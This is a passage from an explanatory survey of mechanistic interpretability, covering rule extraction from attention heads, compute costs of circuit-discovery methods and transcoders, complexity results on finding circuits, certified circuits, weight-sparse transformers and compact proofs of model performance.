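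One recovered program is a complete counting rule from a model trained to balance brackets nested up to four deep. The model attends evenly to all earlier symbols, which gives it the proportions of opening and closing brackets. It then allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are open.

The number of rules needed also depends on the language they are written in. On the names task, the duplicate-token heads detect that the current name appeared earlier. Describing this with skip-grams takes a separate rule for each name, such as [John] … [John] and [Mary] … [Mary], so a limit of 100 rules would leave out most names. Huang and colleagues' language can express it in one line because it has an operation that matches any symbol with an earlier copy of itself. They doubt that a whole language model would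 reduce to a simple program, but think it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

### Which approach supplies the better raw material

Feature circuits are a better starting point for rules than flow maps, because a rule needs units that a reader can recognize in a new sentence. Features such as "If" or "twitter" provide these units, unlike circuits made of whole heads.

Even a feature circuit does not give a complete rule, because an attribution graph fixes attention at its values on one prompt. The attention scores provide the missing condition, which also makes it possible to find features that would have changed the result.

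A flow map divides up a feature's activation on one prompt, but it doesn't give the conditions under which the feature activates. On "http://video.cnbc.com", it might credit nearly all of the web-address feature's activation to "://". It could not show that "twitter" would have suppressed the feature, because the word isn't in the text. On "http://twitter.com", the feature is inactive, so there is no activation to divide. Comparing maps for many prompts might reveal the exception, but only if the sample included it.

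Amounts are still useful for deciding which rules to write down first. With a short list, the gradient-based ranking, which uses activations on real text, covered more of the active cases than a ranking based on the weights alone. Relevance coefficients could replace the gradients in this ranking, as they do in RelP, though Friedman and colleagues did not try this. For whole programs, Huang and colleagues already use circuit discovery to choose which lines to keep, training gates on connections much as edge pruning does.

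## What it costs to recover circuits and rules from large models

Friedman and colleagues extracted their rules from GPT-2 small, and the shortest programs came from even smaller models. Doing the same for a model with thousands of times as many parameters requires computing time to run the model, train any substitute for its parts and search among candidate explanations. It also requires a person or an automated method to interpret the result.

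### Counting passes

We can compare methods by counting how many times they run the model. A forward pass computes the output. A backward pass computes gradients or relevance and takes about one to two times as long. The table gives the passes needed to explain one prompt in terms of $n$ parts. The last column uses $n = 156$, the number of attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small.

| Method | Passes | GPT-2 small |
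|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes, UNPACK | 1 forward | 1 |
| Relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 |
| Attribution patching, RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3 |
| EAP-IG with $m$ steps | $m+2$ forward, $m$ backward | 12 for $m=5$ |
| Patching one part at a time | $n+2$ forward | 158 |
| Learned masks | One forward and one backward per training step | Thousands |
| Patching every subset of parts | $2^n$ forward | About $9\times10^{46}$ |

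Patching needs more passes as the number of parts grows, but gradient and relevance methods don't. Patching becomes slow when the parts are connections, since GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of them and CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million. If a forward pass through CodeLlama-13B took a tenth of a second, patching each connection once on a single prompt would take four and a half days.

Ferrando and Voita report that Information Flow Routes took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 prompts from the names task, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, and describe their method as about 100 times faster. They took the ACDC figure from the paper by Conmy and colleagues, so the hardware may have differed. Flow maps also have a much smaller speed advantage over the circuit methods that most researchers now use, such as attribution patching, which needs only three passes.

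Attribution graphs fall between these extremes. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the computation needed to build a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features, and most of it goes to backward passes through the original model. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 features to trace. To save time, they sometimes start at the output and trace only the features that seem to influence it most.

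### Training the transcoder

Researchers have to train the transcoder before they can compute any graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much computing this would take for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centers.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8\times10^{20}$ | 210 |
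| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9\times10^{21}$ | 3,844 |

A machine with eight of these chips would need about a day for the smaller model and 20 days for the larger one. Compute rises 18-fold for a model about four times the size because the larger transcoder has more features, has longer vectors for each feature, and trains on more text. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had six times as many features as the one in the second row and trained on about five times as many tokens. It presumably took at least 30 times as much compute, unless Haiku is a much smaller model than Gemma 2 9B.

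Researchers do this training once per model and can then explain any number of prompts. They could also train a separate transcoder for each layer. A cross-layer transcoder has about $L/2$ times as many output weights as separate transcoders with the same number of features, where $L$ is the number of layers. But it needs fewer features, and Ameisen and colleagues found that it did as well or better on their measures with the same training compute. Using the model's own neurons requires no extra training, and in 2025 Ameisen and colleagues still expected graphs built from raw neurons to yield many interesting insights.

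### 604 million pairs per head

To extract rules, researchers also need to consider how features combine. Friedman and colleagues used a dictionary of 24,576 features for the input to each head. Any feature can act as the query and any feature as the key, so each head has

$$24{,}576^2\approx 604\text{ million}$$

attention scores. The arithmetic is cheap. A head in GPT-2 small represents each query and key with 64 numbers, so the full table takes about 39 billion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in a fraction of a second. The hard part is deciding which pairs to test on text and write down as rules.

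Friedman and colleagues used a heuristic that keeps only 10,000 pairs for each output feature, or about one in 60,000. This saves a lot of work, but because the heuristic selects keys with high value scores, it misses distractors such as "twitter", which the researchers had to search for separately.

The remaining rules are far too many to read. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads with 2,048 output features each, or about 295,000 features to describe. At 100 rules per feature, the attention heads alone would have about 29 million rules. With a dictionary of a million features, each head would have a trillion pairs of features.

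### Why the best circuit is hard to find

Searching for circuits may remain hard even with faster computers. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied which questions about circuits have efficient algorithms. They worked with multilayer perceptrons, networks like a transformer's MLP blocks, and treated each neuron as a separate part.

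They used three standard ideas from complexity theory. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm that always solved it could also be used to quickly solve thousands of famous problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm. "Fast" means that the running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, rather than exponentially, like $2^n$.

Some hard problems are manageable when one quantity stays small. Suppose we want to find a circuit of $k=5$ neurons in a network of $n=10{,}000$. Trying every set of five neurons would take about $8\times10^{17}$ steps. An algorithm that takes $2^k\times n$ steps would need only 320,000, because the exponential part depends on $k$ alone. A problem is fixed-parameter hard if it probably has no algorithm of this faster kind.

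A problem is inapproximable if no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a nearly optimal answer. For circuits, this means none can guarantee a result within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or within any chosen percentage of its size. Adolfi and colleagues also considered algorithms that are occasionally wrong or occasionally slow.

The table gives their main results. "Hard" means at least NP-hard or the equivalent for counting problems, and "fast" means an efficient algorithm exists.

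| What to find | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of limited size | Hard | Hard |
| A minimal sufficient circuit of limited size | Hard | Hard |
| A minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | Hard | Hard |
| A small set of neurons whose patched activations fix the output | Hard | Hard |
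| The number of sufficient circuits | Hard | Hard |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential | Fast | Open |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another | Fast | Open |

A sufficient circuit gives the same answer as the whole network when it runs alone. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit is necessary in a strong sense, because removing it disables all of them, including any backups.

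Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even if the circuit itself is small and the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights. The smallest sufficient circuit is also inapproximable under every notion of approximation studied.

Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is harder still. We can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but to check it on every input we have to search for one where it fails, which may itself be a hard problem. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why some circuits look faithful on the test prompts but fail on others.

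The fast algorithm for finding a circuit with one essential neuron is a binary search. It puts the neurons in any order and considers deleting them one by one. The network works at the start and fails by the end, so at least one deletion must break it. Testing the network with the first half of the list deleted shows which half contains such a deletion, and repeating this finds it. For 10,000 neurons, this takes about 14 tests. The resulting circuit works and needs that one neuron, but it may also contain thousands of neurons it doesn't need.

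ACDC has a similar limitation. It runs in a reasonable time because it considers each connection only once, and Adolfi and colleagues conclude from this that it is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem. They think it finds circuits with at least one essential part, which can resemble minimal circuits without being minimal.

These worst-case theorems show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm works for every network, but trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Engineers routinely use software to solve large instances of satisfiability, the best-known NP-hard problem. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some circuit problems into satisfiability problems and use the same software.

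Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that circuits might be easier to find in trained networks, but write that the evidence so far "speaks against this", citing cases where existing methods found unfaithful or unnecessarily large circuits. This evidence is fairly weak, since a poor method can also fail on an easy problem. The theorems also require a circuit to reproduce the output exactly, whereas most researchers would accept one that recovers 90% of a logit difference. The paper leaves approximate circuits to future work. Its results are a good reason to doubt that a circuit is the smallest possible, though researchers may still be able to find useful ones.

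### Circuits with guarantees

Two groups published methods in 2026 for finding circuits with proven properties. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's across a whole region of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. The method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network so both receive the same input. A verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, then checks that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance.

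They compared this with an ordinary search that only checks sample inputs. Both searches remove one part at a time, much as ACDC does. The table shows averages over 100 circuits for each of four image classifiers. "Holds" is the share of ordinary circuits that stayed within the tolerance across the whole region, which is 100% for certified circuits.

| Images | Ordinary search | Parts | Holds | Certified search | Parts |
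|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| Airport runways | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

The certified circuits are only slightly larger, but finding them took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long. The researchers also certified circuits against changes in the activations that replace the rest of the network, which took up to an hour and a half per circuit. When they used zeros or averages as replacements without certification, 33% to 63% of the circuits passed the same test.

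Hadad and colleagues also show why removing one part at a time can leave a circuit with more parts than it needs. Suppose a network takes the XOR of three parts, which compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing any single part changes the output, so the search stops with all three. Removing both copies of $x_1$ together would leave a correct circuit with one part.

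This can't happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that certain combinations of their guarantees have this property, and that a single pass through the parts then gives a circuit with nothing left to remove. Ordinary patching tests on language models generally lack this property. For example, adding a negative name mover to a faithful circuit can move the circuit's logit difference too far from the model's.

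The verifiers are the main obstacle to using this method on language models. They can handle image networks with millions of parameters but still have great difficulty with transformers. The method is therefore far from working on models like Llama 3.1 8B, and it is already so slow on small classifiers that it can't be scaled up much.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove something more modest at a much lower cost. Their guarantee is that a circuit would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced a few of the example prompts. They draw 1,000 random subsets of the examples and run an existing method, such as EAP-IG, on each. A connection enters the circuit only if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the results. If each example has a probability $p$ of being left out of a subset, the guarantee covers up to

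$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

changes to the examples, with 99.9% confidence. With $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.6$, $r$ is 1. Leaving out 90% of the examples each time raises it to 5, so a stronger guarantee requires a larger collection of examples.

A thousand runs took about 2.4 times as long as a single run, because EAP-IG's passes for one example can be reused for every subset that contains it. On the names task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the connections, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. On the year-span task, the figures were 1% and 4%.

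This method addresses the instability of circuits across samples of prompts, and it takes little enough compute to be practical for larger models, though Anani and colleagues have not yet tested it on any. It does not prove that the circuit is faithful or that no other circuit would do as well. If a discovery method made the same mistake on every subset, that mistake would be certified. And 12.9% of GPT-2 small's connections is still about 4,000, too many for a person to interpret one by one.

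### Training models that are easier to explain

Researchers can train a model whose circuits are small to begin with, instead of improving the search. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

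Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they learned which parts of the model to keep and replaced the rest with their average activations. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, each edge a single weight. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model writes.

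Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This counting rule should fail on very long lists, because the brackets make up a smaller share of the text and the average falls. The model should then write one bracket where it needs two. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this error. Dense models of similar ability made it too, which suggests that they use a similar method.

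Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models that yield small circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They could not scale the approach beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models.

They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model to match the dense one layer by layer, along with small networks called bridges that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into a four-layer dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect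 was weaker. Both results are preliminary, and a sparse model trained this way is another substitute that might not work like the original.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) applies the approach to single weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike the weights of Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. Researchers may therefore be able to read some rules directly from a sparse model's weights without first choosing a task.

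### Proofs that reward understanding

A good explanation should also save work for someone who wants to prove how well a model performs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tests this idea on 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. Each model receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and then copies what it attends to.

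Without an explanation, the only way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) inputs. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use the explanation to avoid most of this work. The table shows three of them, with the average accuracy each guarantees.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the model's answers | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
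| The separation of where the head looks from what it copies | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation, including how attention grows with the number | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second but guarantees much less, because the explanation doesn't perfectly match the model and a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

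Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of small unexplained effects as the main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models. Suppose an explanation ignores ten effects, each of which could shift a logit by up to 0.1 in either direction. In practice they would mostly cancel and shift it by perhaps 0.3, but a proof has to allow for a shift of 1. As the number of layers grows, these allowances can exceed the difference between two logits, and the proof then can't guarantee which one is larger.

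*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for evaluating mechanistic explanations found by any method, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. Compact proofs are therefore a stricter test than faithfulness on sample prompts. So far, though, they have been used only on transformers far smaller than GPT-2 small.

### Who interprets the parts

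Even in the sparse models, Gao and colleagues needed about a researcher-day to interpret each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen these circuits for their apparent simplicity. At that rate, one person would need about four working years to interpret the circuits for 1,000 behaviours. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be so large that researchers may have to rely on AI to interpret them.

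AI already does some of this work. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons, and Hayes and colleagues used a language model to write programs for attention heads. Gao and colleagues suspect that the quality of the units now limits such automation more than the AI's ability does. If so, any agent would have more success explaining a neuron with one main job than one that mixes several.

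Automation reduces the work of writing explanations more than the work of checking them. An agent needs the attention scores to find an exception like "twitter", and it has to run the model on new text to confirm it. Testing each of the 29 million possible rules for GPT-2 small's heads on ten new sentences would take 290 million runs if every rule needed its own sentences. Sharing test sentences between rules would greatly reduce that number, but an exception that rarely occurs in ordinary text would still need a sentence written to test it.
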